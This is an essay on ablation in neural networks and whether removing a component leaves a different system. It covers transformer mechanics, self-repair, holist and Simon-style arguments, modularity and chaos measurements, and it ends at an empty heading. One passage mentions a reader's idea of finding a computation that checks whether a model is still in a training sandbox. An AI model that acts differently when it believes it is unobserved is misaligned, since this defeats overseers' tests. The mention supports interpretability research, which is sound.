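# Do neural networks come apart? Testing whether removing a component breaks a network beyond repair

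## Network components and what it means to remove one

Ablation means removing one part of a trained neural network and running the network without it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use ablation to infer what each part does. If a language model no longer completes a sentence with the right name after a part is removed, that part presumably had something to do with names. This inference is reasonable when the network consists of parts with separable functions. It fails if removing any part leaves a different system, because the experiment then describes the damaged network rather than the original. Which of these is closer to the truth is largely an empirical question, and a series of tests bears on it.

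A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Large language models have billions of weights, sometimes trillions, and nobody sets them by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training sets them, starting from random values. The network predicts the next word in a snippet of text, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network turns an input into an output.

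A network has weights, which are the same for every input, and activations, which are the values its parts compute for a particular input. An ablation can act on either. Zeroing a set of weights removes a part for every input until someone restores the weights, while overwriting an activation removes the part's contribution to a single run.

### One run of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, which needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token, and this vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running total to which every later layer adds its output. A layer has an attention part and an MLP part,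 so for one token:

stream after the layer = stream before + attention output + MLP output

GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues analyzed it in detail in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers for each token.

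Information passes from one token position to another only through attention. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads that work in parallel. A head compares the current position with itself and every earlier position, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up what it extracts from those positions in proportion to the weights. Because heads have no access to later positions, only the last position can draw on the whole text, so the prediction of the next word comes from there. Wang and colleagues found a few heads in the late layers of GPT-2 small that copy names. In one of their test prompts, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". Across many such prompts, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention weight on the right name, and their output raises that name's score.

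The MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a non-linear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, sets how much of its fixed output vector the neuron adds to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a memory lookup, in which one set of weights detects a pattern and another supplies what to add when the pattern is present.

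Heads and neurons are natural units for removal because each adds its own vector to the stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses these two as its basic units. But a component can be any part that someone can remove or replace: a whole layer, a head, a neuron, a direction in the stream, a single weight or a piece of a weight matrix.

Before each attention or MLP part, and again at the end, the model normalises the stream. In the common variant RMSNorm, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies a learned scaling. As a result, ablating a component can change entries of the normalised vector that the component did not contribute to. Suppose the stream is (1, 7). Its root mean square is 5, and dividing by it gives (0.2, 1.4). Removing a component that contributed (0, 6) leaves (1, 1), which has a root mean square of 1 and so stays (1, 1) after division. The first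 number has gone from 0.2 to 1.

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. On the Mary and John sentences, GPT-2 small gives the right name a mean probability of 49%, and the right name's logit is on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A gap of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

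To write more than one token, the model appends each token it chooses to the input and runs again. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs, and a mistake in an early run becomes part of the input to every later run.

Researchers often want a single number for how well a model predicts text in general, and the usual choice is perplexity. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average these probabilities by multiplying them and taking the *n*th root, and invert:

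perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a short text, the product of the probabilities is 1/64. Its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that root, 4. A model that chose evenly among four options for each token would have the same perplexity. Lower is better, and an ablation that halves every probability doubles the perplexity.

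### Taking a component out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a vocabulary of just three words, and that at the end of the Mary and John sentence it computes logits of 3 for "Mary", 2 for "the" and 1 for "John". Softmax gives "Mary" 67%. One attention head had added 2 to the logit of "Mary" and nothing to the others. We run the model again with that head's output set to zero, the logit falls to 1, and the probability of "Mary" drops to 21%. That is an ablation: remove the head, and compare the right word before and after. (Zero is only one possible replacement. An average value or a value from another input will also serve, and the choice matters a good deal.)

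A drop in performance after ablating a component doesn't by itself show which information the component handles. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that when a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations carry the information that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the statement concerns a location. Ablating a component lowers performance if the component matters to any of these.

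Activation patching narrows this down. Researchers run the model on a source prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and save the activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace a single component's value with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift suggests that the component handles the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead identify components that handle the language. The technique also works on the stream. Lincroft and colleagues copied the entire layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from an Eiffel Tower prompt into a Colosseum prompt, and the model answered "Paris".

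### Direct and total effect

The invented example left out everything that happens after the head. A simple diagram of the whole path has three boxes, where A is the head, B is a later MLP layer, and C is the output. One arrow runs straight from A to C, because the head's vector stays in the residual stream to the end. Another runs from A to B, because the MLP layer's input includes the head's vector, and a third runs from B to C.

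The direct effect of removing A is what happens along the arrow from A to C alone, with B held at the value it had in the intact run. The total effect is the whole change in C when B recomputes its output from the altered stream. Here are the numbers again, with two ways in which B might respond:

| | Logit of "Mary" | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 67% |
| A removed, B held fixed (direct effect) | 1 | 21% |
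| A removed, B had relied on A and now adds 1 less | 0 | 9% |
| A removed, B now adds 1 more | 2 | 42% |

The direct effect on the logit is −2 in every row. The total effect is −3 in the third row and −1 in the last, where B compensates for part of the loss. Researchers call this response self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) set out these definitions for language models and show how to measure each quantity. Ablating a component and rerunning the model gives the total effect. Multiplying the component's output by the unembedding matrix, with the final normalisation factor held at its value in the intact model, gives approximately the direct effect. They note that only components at the last token position can have a direct effect on the next word, because anything computed at an earlier position must pass through an attention head to reach the last one.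 A head that acts at the earlier word "John" therefore has a direct effect of zero, even though it may be indispensable.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early application of these ideas to gender bias in language models, notes that in linear models the total effect equals the direct effect plus the effect that travels through other components. Transformers are not linear, so for them this sum can only approximate the total.

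### Why remove anything

A network's activations are an incomplete guide to how it works, because they can carry information that the network never uses. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured the loss in accuracy. Some of the neurons were easy to interpret because they responded only to, say, cats. These "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with no recognisable preference, which the activations alone could not have shown.

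The model for removing network components was the lesion study in neuroscience. After surgeons removed most of the hippocampus of the patient known as H.M., he could no longer form new memories, and researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for forming them. The inference is stronger with a double dissociation, which *Methods matter* defines as damage to one area impairing function A but not B, while damage to a different area impairs B but not A. Lesion studies can mislead because damage at one site can disturb distant healthy ones, an effect neuroscientists call diaschisis.

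Lesion experiments can mislead badly, and this is clearest in a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip of an early Atari console and removed its transistors one at a time, checking whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because they implement simple operations, like addition, that this game happened to need in a way the others did not. It would therefore be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if the behaviour tested had been a single isolated operation, and this advice carries over quite well to language models.

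Recent work also takes the parallel with brain damage literally. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) argues that damaged language models reproduce types of aphasia, the language disorders that follow brain injury. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed weights in five models of about a billion parameters and scored more than 112,000 outputs for clinical symptoms. All the symptoms appeared, though in proportions largely unlike those in human patients. The team treats a lesion as a stress test and doesn't infer a part's normal function from the symptoms, which seems appropriately cautious.

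### Four meanings of "a different system"

Every ablation formally produces a different system. McGrath and colleagues define the altered network as a new model, identical to the old one except that one component's function has become a constant. By that definition, the complaint that a network "becomes a different system" when it loses a part is always true, and nothing follows from it. People who make this complaint must mean something stronger, and there are at least four possibilities.

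They may mean that small disturbances grow. A slightly wrong value in layer 3 could cause a larger error in layer 4, and the error could keep growing through later layers, or from one generated token to the next, until the run has nothing in common with the intact network's. Chaos theory measures this growth with the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate.

They may mean that removal does large damage. The damage varies greatly with the part removed. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which most attention heads could be removed with little effect, and other work in which losing a handful of neurons reduced a model to repetitive noise. When Roll and colleagues ablated single layers of a model with 7 billion parameters, they detected no symptoms. Even large damage is weak evidence of entanglement, since pulling the main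 fuse darkens a whole house even though its circuits are separate.

A third possibility is that the effect of removing several components together differs from the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. If component C needs only one of A and B, removing either alone does nothing, but removing both breaks C. If C needs both, removing either one breaks it, and removing the other as well does no further damage. Something like the first case occurs in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed well on the Mary and John task when they knocked out any single MLP layer after the first, but failed when they knocked out all of those layers together.

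Finally, the claim may be that neither the remaining components during the same run nor further training can repair the damage. In neurology, *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* raises the similar question of whether a brain region still counts as "necessary" if symptoms last only until the surviving circuitry adapts.

A network could fit one of these descriptions and none of the others. For example, losing a critical neuron might break a model that damps small disturbances and recovers after brief retraining. Evidence for one description therefore does not support the others, so each is tested separately.

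## Stating the two views so that an experiment can contradict them

People who disagree about whether networks can be separated into understandable parts rarely state their positions in a form that an ablation could refute. Some hold a kind of holism, and think that nobody can understand a trained network part by part. Others, who are interpretability researchers, think that the right parts exist and that the task is to find them. Both sides have arguments that predate any particular experiment, and those arguments imply different results.

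### The argument from complex systems

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott defend the holistic view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They criticise mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a behaviour to specific neurons and circuits.

Hendrycks and Hiscott define a complex system as one with countless weak, non-linear connections among a huge number of components, and with emergent properties that a smaller number of the same components would lack. Scientists study such systems at a higher level than their individual components. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. Large AI models are complex systems too, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think this is no accident, because more complex models have turned out to be more powerful. They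 conclude that researchers should start from patterns of activity across many neurons, as the two have done in their own work, and put fewer resources into individual circuits.

They also argue that an advanced model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could presumably be far smaller. A short explanation would have to omit the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

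Finally, they cite past failures in the field. In 2023 a DeepMind team worked for months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did worse. Such failures show that particular methods have not worked, which is compatible with either view.

Being complex in this sense does not stop a network from being a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* quotes the philosopher Stuart Glennan, who defines a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts. Countless weak connections do not make a system hard to take apart either. Suppose that a component's value is 10 plus one hundredth of the value of each of 1,000 other components, all of which stay at 10. Its value is 110. Removing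 one of the others lowers it by 0.1, and removing all of them lowers it by 100, which is the sum of the separate effects. The non-linearity in the definition would cause trouble if it means that effects do not add up.

Hendrycks and Hiscott mention that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They read this as a sign that the organisation of the components matters more than any single component. They may be right, but their view then does not predict that removing a part will do great damage, so someone who expects this can't cite them in support.

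### Computational irreducibility

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay from 2022, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future, so the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. The solar system is not irreducible, since astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating every moment in between. According to ecologists quoted in the essay, ecosystems often are irreducible, because nobody can list in advance which features of a niche will matter, the communities are complicated, and new niches keep appearing.

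The essay argues that biological systems are the best comparison for large neural networks, and that the same sources of irreducibility probably apply to a future general AI in its environment. If so, the most efficient way to predict what the AI will do in an environment is to run it there. Studying its circuits is unlikely to give reliable predictions about unfamiliar situations. Simple, coarse models might give reliable predictions, but only about a few things. The essay's cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, which spent years and $1.6 billion trying to simulate a brain from the neurons up.

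One reader, Erik, observed that nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, yet anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. He suggested that researchers might similarly learn something important just by finding a computation that checks whether a model is still in a training sandbox, though he thought this story optimistic. Another reader, Beth, objected that humans would also be irreducible by the argument's standard, even though people predict one another all the time from goals and habits. The author agreed and said the main point had been how hard it is to read intentions from a brain.

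A third reader, Beren, listed the advantages of studying networks instead of brains. Researchers can read every weight and activation, make exact copies and repeat an experiment as often as they like. The author expected these advantages to speed up the work only moderately, and clarified that progress would be slow but not zero. Another commenter complained that "irreducible" turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no property. Simplified models predict well in chemistry and badly in ecology, and it is hard to know in advance whether interpretability will be more like chemistry or ecology.

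That complaint seems right, and there is another reason irreducibility matters less for ablation than for forecasting. The essay concerns predictions made without running the system, but a researcher who removes a head and watches the output is running the model. Irreducibility would undermine the experiment only if results on the tested inputs were no guide to results on other inputs. It also does not imply that small disturbances grow, since the ecologists state that an irreducible system need not be chaotic.

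### Simon's case for weakly linked parts

The classic argument for the opposing view comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Simon agreed with the holists that the many parts of a complex system interact in a non-simple way, which makes it hard to infer the behaviour of the whole from the parts. But he thought that such systems usually consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems in turn, and that the links between subsystems are much weaker than the links inside them.

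His reason for expecting this is a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the piece on the bench falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. Suppose that the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added. Tempus then completes about 44 watches in a million attempts, while Hora completes nine in ten of his units. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch, but an interruption costs him the work on about 5 parts, compared with 100 for Tempus. Putting these together gives the ratio of their working times:

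(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4,000

Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon inferred that evolution, which also has to build complicated things despite interruptions, will mostly produce systems with stable sub-units.

Neural networks do not arise in this way, because training adjusts all the weights together and nothing falls apart between steps. Simon's example of a safe fits better. A safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each would take about fifty billion billion attempts to open by blind trial, but only 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting. Training provides a similar signal, the direction in which to change each weight, but that direction depends on the current values of the other weights, so they cannot be set independently as the dials can. Simon's argument gives researchers a reason to look for parts in a network but only weak evidence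 that they will find them.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. He imagined a building with perfect insulation in its outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After several hours the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, but in the long run it depends on the others only in aggregate, and one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperature.

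The same idea can be expressed mathematically with a table of the rates at which heat flows between every two cubicles, with the cubicles grouped by room. In a nearly decomposable system, all the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small threshold ε. Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems meet this condition, and that how few depends on ε, but he thought that systems in nature often do. He also suggested that the world may look hierarchical partly because systems without this structure escape human understanding.

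*Simon on complexity* (2013) notes that the 1962 paper does not deal with non-linearity and calls it a problem for near-decomposability. The link between two cubicles in the building has a fixed strength, but in a non-linear system the strength of a link can depend on the system's state. For example, if B adds 0.01 × B² to A, it contributes 1 when B is 10 and 100 when B is 100. A network could therefore be nearly decomposable on ordinary text but strongly coupled on unusual text, and an experiment that used only ordinary text would not reveal the coupling.

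Simon also partly answers the argument from length. A description can be shorter than the thing it describes if the thing repeats itself. He reduced an array of 64 letters to 35 symbols by naming its recurring blocks. A network that can lose whole layers and behave much as before presumably has some redundancy too, though reducing terabytes to a paragraph is much more drastic. An explanation of a single behaviour also doesn't need to cover the whole model.

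### The strength of the links and the choice of parts

A system of two components shows how much depends on the strength of a link:

A = 10 + c·B
B = 10 + c·A

Both values settle at 10/(1 − c). If c is 0.01, A is about 10.1, and removing B by setting it to zero lowers A to 10, a loss of 1%. If c is 0.9, A is 100, and removing B lowers it to 10, a loss of 90%. There is no natural point between these extremes at which the system stops being decomposable, so anyone who claims it is decomposable has to state a tolerance, as Simon did with ε.

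A single run of a transformer has no such loop, because later layers cannot affect earlier ones. Suppose A is fixed at 10 and B still depends on A. With c at 0.9, removing A reduces B from 19 to 10, a loss of 47%. The loop returns when the model writes text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

The result also depends on which components are removed. Consider a network with two pairs of components, A₁ with A₂ and B₁ with B₂. Each component's value is 10, plus 0.9 times its partner's value, plus 0.01 times the value of the component with the same number in the other pair. All four values settle at about 111. Removing B₁ and B₂ lowers A₁ to 100, a loss of 10%. Removing A₂ and B₂ lowers A₁ to about 10.1, a loss of 91%. Both experiments remove two of the four components, but A₁ loses less in the first because that removal cuts only the weak links between the pairs.

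*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as decomposing a network and studying its parts in isolation, but also says that networks do not naturally decompose into architectural components. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to span several layers. Networks could still divide into parts of another kind. A researcher who only ever grouped A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂ would wrongly conclude that the four-component system has no separable parts. Researchers are therefore looking for other candidates, such as directions in the stream or pieces of weight matrices.

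Sharkey and colleagues admit that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of the "features" that many of its methods look for. If researchers can always blame a failure on the choice of parts, no experiment will ever count against this position. They can avoid this by specifying in advance the parts, the inputs, the measure of output and the tolerance. The claim then becomes that descriptions of these parts predict what will happen when researchers remove some of them. This fits Sharkey and colleagues' standard for understanding a network, which is being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

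Holists, by contrast, have to claim that no manageable set of parts would pass such a test. Nobody can try every set, so evidence for their view can only build up gradually, as promising sets fail it.

### Changing one mechanism and leaving the others alone

In *What Is a Mechanism?*, the philosopher of science Woodward (2002) requires that it be possible in principle to change the behaviour of one part of a mechanism independently of the others. He calls this condition modularity, and it does not concern the strength of links. A longer version of the definition, quoted in *Woodward on mechanisms* (2011), adds that a description of the mechanism should let people see how its output will vary when the parts change.

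The two-component system is modular whatever the value of c, because removing B replaces the rule for B with B = 0 and leaves the rule for A as 10 + c·B. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines an intervention as replacing the equation for one variable and leaving the other equations as they are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. Even at c = 0.9, when the damage is large, someone who knows both rules can calculate that A will fall from 100 to 10.

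An ablation works the same way. Overwriting one head's output leaves the weights of every other component unchanged. An ablation is cleaner than most medical experiments, because giving patients a drug can also help them by making them feel cared for. Woodward excludes such effects by requiring that an intervention affect the outcome only through the variable it targets.

Heads and neurons are therefore modular by construction, and no ablation could show otherwise. But an ablation can show that a description of what they do no longer holds. If researchers describe a head as copying names, and it starts doing something else once another head is removed, the description has failed even though the head's weights haven't changed. A test of modularity has to check such descriptions both before and after the removal.

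Cartwright doubts that causal systems have to be modular. Her example in *Modularity* (Cartwright 2001) is a toaster whose lever pushes out the rack and also breaks the circuit. Bolts join the rack to the lever, so while the toaster is intact nothing can move the rack alone. Yet the lever clearly causes the rack to move. Cartwright does not count the bolts as a separate cause, even though somebody could unscrew them, because they are part of the design that makes the toaster's causes work. She also imagines a bomb that nobody can defuse, and a device sealed in a vacuum so that nobody can reach one step of its mechanism without affecting all of them. If causation required modularity, either such devices would be impossible or their steps would not cause one another.

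In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) replied that some of Cartwright's criticisms had not persuaded them. But they limited their reply to rebuilding their central argument for the causal Markov condition, a principle that connects causes with probabilities, and casting doubt on one of her claims about it.

The sealed device poses no problem for interpretability, since researchers can reach every activation in a network whose weights they have. The toaster does pose a problem, because a single neuron can serve two unrelated functions. Zeroing that neuron disables both, and someone who can remove only whole neurons cannot separate them. Dividing the network into different parts might separate them. Even if no division did, the network could still be comprehensible, since people understand toasters.

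### What each view predicts

Of the four things people may mean by "a different system", the growth of small disturbances does the least to distinguish the two views. Two unconnected chaotic systems are fully decomposable, so a disturbance counts against separable parts only if it spreads from one part to the rest. Neither view implies that every removal is catastrophic. Hendrycks and Hiscott treat the survival of networks that have lost layers as a sign of flexibility, and would presumably expect a good deal of repair. Removing several components together is more informative, because the two views disagree about whether anyone can predict the result. The predictions below are inferences from the arguments, whose proponents did not state them in this form.

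| Meaning | If the parts are separable | If they are not | Evidence against separable parts | Evidence against holism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small disturbances grow | A disturbance stays mostly in the part where it starts | No firm prediction | Tiny changes in most parts soon alter all the others | None, without a firm prediction |
| Removal does large damage | Damage falls on particular abilities | Most removals do little, and any damage is diffuse | Removing any part harms unrelated abilities about equally | Removing different parts disables different abilities |
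| Joint effects differ from the sum | Descriptions of the parts and their links predict the joint effects | No manageable description predicts them | Predictions fail on new combinations | Predictions succeed on new combinations and new inputs |
| Damage resists repair | A few identifiable parts account for any recovery | Recovery comes from small changes in many places | No small group of parts explains the recovery | A small group explains nearly all of it |

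## Measuring whether small disturbances grow

Ablations would be hard to interpret if small errors kept growing throughout a run. In 2026, several researchers measured how much such errors grow in trained language models. The growth was milder than the word "chaos" suggests, and even a clear finding of chaos would be weak evidence about whether a network has separable parts.

### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

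A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules, its values stay within bounds without settling into a repeating cycle, and tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The gap between two savings accounts earning the same interest rate also grows exponentially, but the balances are not chaotic, because they have no upper bound and are easy to predict.

The standard small example is the logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) at every step. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82, 0.59, 0.97, 0.11 and 0.40. Starting from 0.201, it gives almost the same numbers at first, but the eighth is 0.13. The gap grows from 0.001 to 0.273 in eight steps, by an average factor of about 2.02 per step. The natural logarithm of that factor, 0.70, is an estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. Over a long run the exponent of this map is ln 2, or 0.69, so a small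 gap doubles in a typical step.

A system with many numbers needs a table, the Jacobian, of how strongly each number after a step responds to a small change in each number before it. Multiplying the Jacobians of K successive steps gives the response over all of them. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, defines the finite-time Lyapunov exponent as

Λ = (1/K) · ln σ(J_K × … × J₂ × J₁)

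where σ is the largest factor by which the product stretches any disturbance. A disturbance of size δ then reaches size 1 after about ln(1/δ)/Λ steps. If an error of 10⁻¹⁰ doubles at every step, Λ is 0.69 and ln(1/δ) is 23, so the error reaches order 1 after about 33 steps. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller gains only ten more steps, which is why weather forecasts have a limited horizon however good the instruments are.

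Nobody has to compute full Jacobians to estimate the exponent. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, compares two copies of the system:

1. Run the system for a while (usually 300 steps) and discard these steps, so that the measurement depends less on the starting point.
2. Copy the state and move the copy by a tiny distance, such as 10⁻⁶.
3. Advance both by one step, and record the natural logarithm of the new distance divided by the old one.
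4. Pull the copy back towards the original until the distance is 10⁻⁶ again.
5. Repeat the last two steps, usually 300 times, and average the logarithms.

Without the fourth step, the gap would soon be as large as the system and stop growing. Jones also repeats some measurements with a different tiny distance. A real exponent stays the same, while a false one caused by rounding errors rises as the distance shrinks.

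Multiplying together the largest possible stretch of each step overstates how much a disturbance grows, because the disturbance usually leaves one step pointing in a direction that the next step stretches less. In one of Jones's scans, this method gave a median exponent of about 3.0 for chaotic runs, when the true median was 0.30. It gave about 2.6 for runs that had settled into a repeating loop.

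### Layers, training steps and generated tokens

A disturbance in a language model can grow from layer to layer within one run, from one training step to the next, or from one generated token to the next. Farid calls these the model's three clocks. Each has its own exponent, and a result for one does not carry over to the others.

Each layer counts as one step, so there are only between 6 and about 100 steps. The classical Lyapunov exponent is a limit over infinitely many steps, so it doesn't exist here, and the sign of the finite-time exponent is not very informative. Over 30 layers, a disturbance that grows by a factor of 1.05 per layer becomes about 4 times as large, while one that grows by a factor of 1.3 becomes about 2,600 times as large. Both exponents are positive, but small errors remain small in the first network.

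In training, the disturbance is a slight change to the weights or the order of the data, and the question is whether two runs still end with similar networks. Farid cites a 2019 finding by Frankle and colleagues that runs are sensitive to the random order of the data early in training. Farid removed that randomness in an experiment by training a single-block transformer on all the data at every step. Across 26 runs, the largest factor by which two steps multiplied a small difference ranged from 0.9998 to 1.019. Even at 1.019, a difference would take about 74 steps to double, and Farid describes the dynamics as neutral or weakly chaotic.

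The outcome was more sensitive to the step size, which controls how far each update moves the weights. With one random seed, training failed at a step size of 1.68 but succeeded at a larger one, 2.47. These results matter for ablation only when someone retrains the damaged network, because ablation itself doesn't change the other weights.

### Random networks and the edge of chaos

The theory of chaos in neural networks is much older than language models. In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers studied networks with random connections whose outputs feed back into them, and found that such networks become chaotic once the connections are strong enough. In 2016 Poole and colleagues found a similar transition in networks that have layers instead of feedback, again with random weights and no training. Farid gives the quantity that separates the two regimes when the layers are very wide:

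χ₁ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√Q · G)²]

Here σ_w² is the variance of the random weights, scaled for layer width, and φ′ is the slope of the neurons' non-linear function. G is a random number from the standard bell curve, and Q is the value that neurons' mean squared input settles at after many layers, so √Q · G represents a typical neuron's input. χ₁ is therefore σ_w² times the average squared slope. Two nearly identical inputs become more alike from layer to layer if χ₁ is below 1 (the ordered regime) and less alike if it is above 1 (the chaotic regime). The slope of tanh, a common choice of function, never exceeds 1, so a tanh network can be chaotic only if σ_w² exceeds 1.

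Order also causes problems, because differences between inputs fade with depth. If χ₁ is 0.9, only about 4% of the initial dissimilarity between two inputs is left after 30 layers, so later layers respond to both almost identically. Schoenholz and colleagues showed, also in 2016, that the depth signals can reach grows without limit as χ₁ approaches 1, and that very deep networks are trainable only near this boundary, the "edge of chaos".

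These networks had no residual connections, which carry the residual stream past each layer and make the transition less abrupt. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) cites a 2017 analysis by Yang and Schoenholz in which residual connections changed exponential growth or decay into growth or decay by a power of the depth. Over 30 layers, doubling at each layer gives a factor of about a billion, whereas growth with the square of the depth gives 900.

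Normalisation also limits disturbances. In the earlier example, RMSNorm divided the stream (1, 7) by 5. If a disturbance makes that stream 10% longer, to (1.1, 7.7), the normalised vector is the same, so the disturbance does not affect the next attention or MLP part. Disturbances in other directions do reach the next part, but they are divided by 5, or by more if the stream is longer. According to Jaca and colleagues, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) found that normalisation drives transformers towards the boundary, with a largest exponent close to zero.

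### Disturbances inside trained models

Training changes a network's weights, so random networks are only a starting point. Farid measured the effect of training on two small models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12, whose developers published copies saved during training. For each copy, Farid estimated how much each layer alone and all the layers together can stretch a disturbance to the residual stream, and averaged the estimates over eight prompts of 16 tokens each.

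| | Pythia-70M, before → after training | Pythia-160M, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of a single layer | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, per layer | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Alignment between layers (1 = perfect) | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

Single layers became much more sensitive during training, but the network as a whole hardly did. The last row shows why. Suppose one layer doubles disturbances in the east–west direction and halves them in the north–south direction, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer doubles some disturbances, but together they leave every disturbance unchanged. Training moved the Pythia models closer to this arrangement, so the disturbances that one layer stretches most are no longer those that the next layer stretches most.

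An exponent of 0.58 over 12 layers means that Pythia-160M can multiply a disturbance by about 1,000. If its layers had been perfectly aligned, the factor would have been in the tens of trillions. The factor of 1,000 applies to the most sensitive direction, so a typical disturbance grows less. The stream also grows from layer to layer, so a disturbance of a given size becomes a smaller share of it. Farid corrected the single-layer figures for this growth but not the whole-stack figures, so the first two rows of the table are not directly comparable. Two small models and eight short prompts are also a narrow basis for conclusions about larger models.

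Jaca and colleagues examined which parts of the layers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, amplify disturbances and which damp them. The MLP could amplify a disturbance in every layer, and it amplified the average disturbance in all but the first few. Attention could also amplify disturbances in every layer, by a factor that grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

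A disturbance changes both what an attention head extracts from each position and how the head distributes its attention weights. The first effect is limited because the head only averages what it extracts and multiplies the result by fixed matrices. Any amplification that depends on the text therefore comes from the change in attention weights. Normalisation then damps the disturbance, and the residual stream carries forward what remains, including any change in the vector's length, which normalisation removes from the input to the next attention or MLP part.

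To see the net effect, Jaca and colleagues slightly disturbed the vector of a single token and followed the disturbance through the complete layers. It grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last few. Doubling the initial disturbance almost exactly doubled its size in the middle layers. A second model, Phi-4-mini, behaved the same way.

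This is hard to reconcile with an error that keeps growing from layer to layer. It is compatible with Farid's positive exponents, because those describe the most sensitive direction, and growth confined to the early layers still produces a positive average.

### Disturbances in generated text

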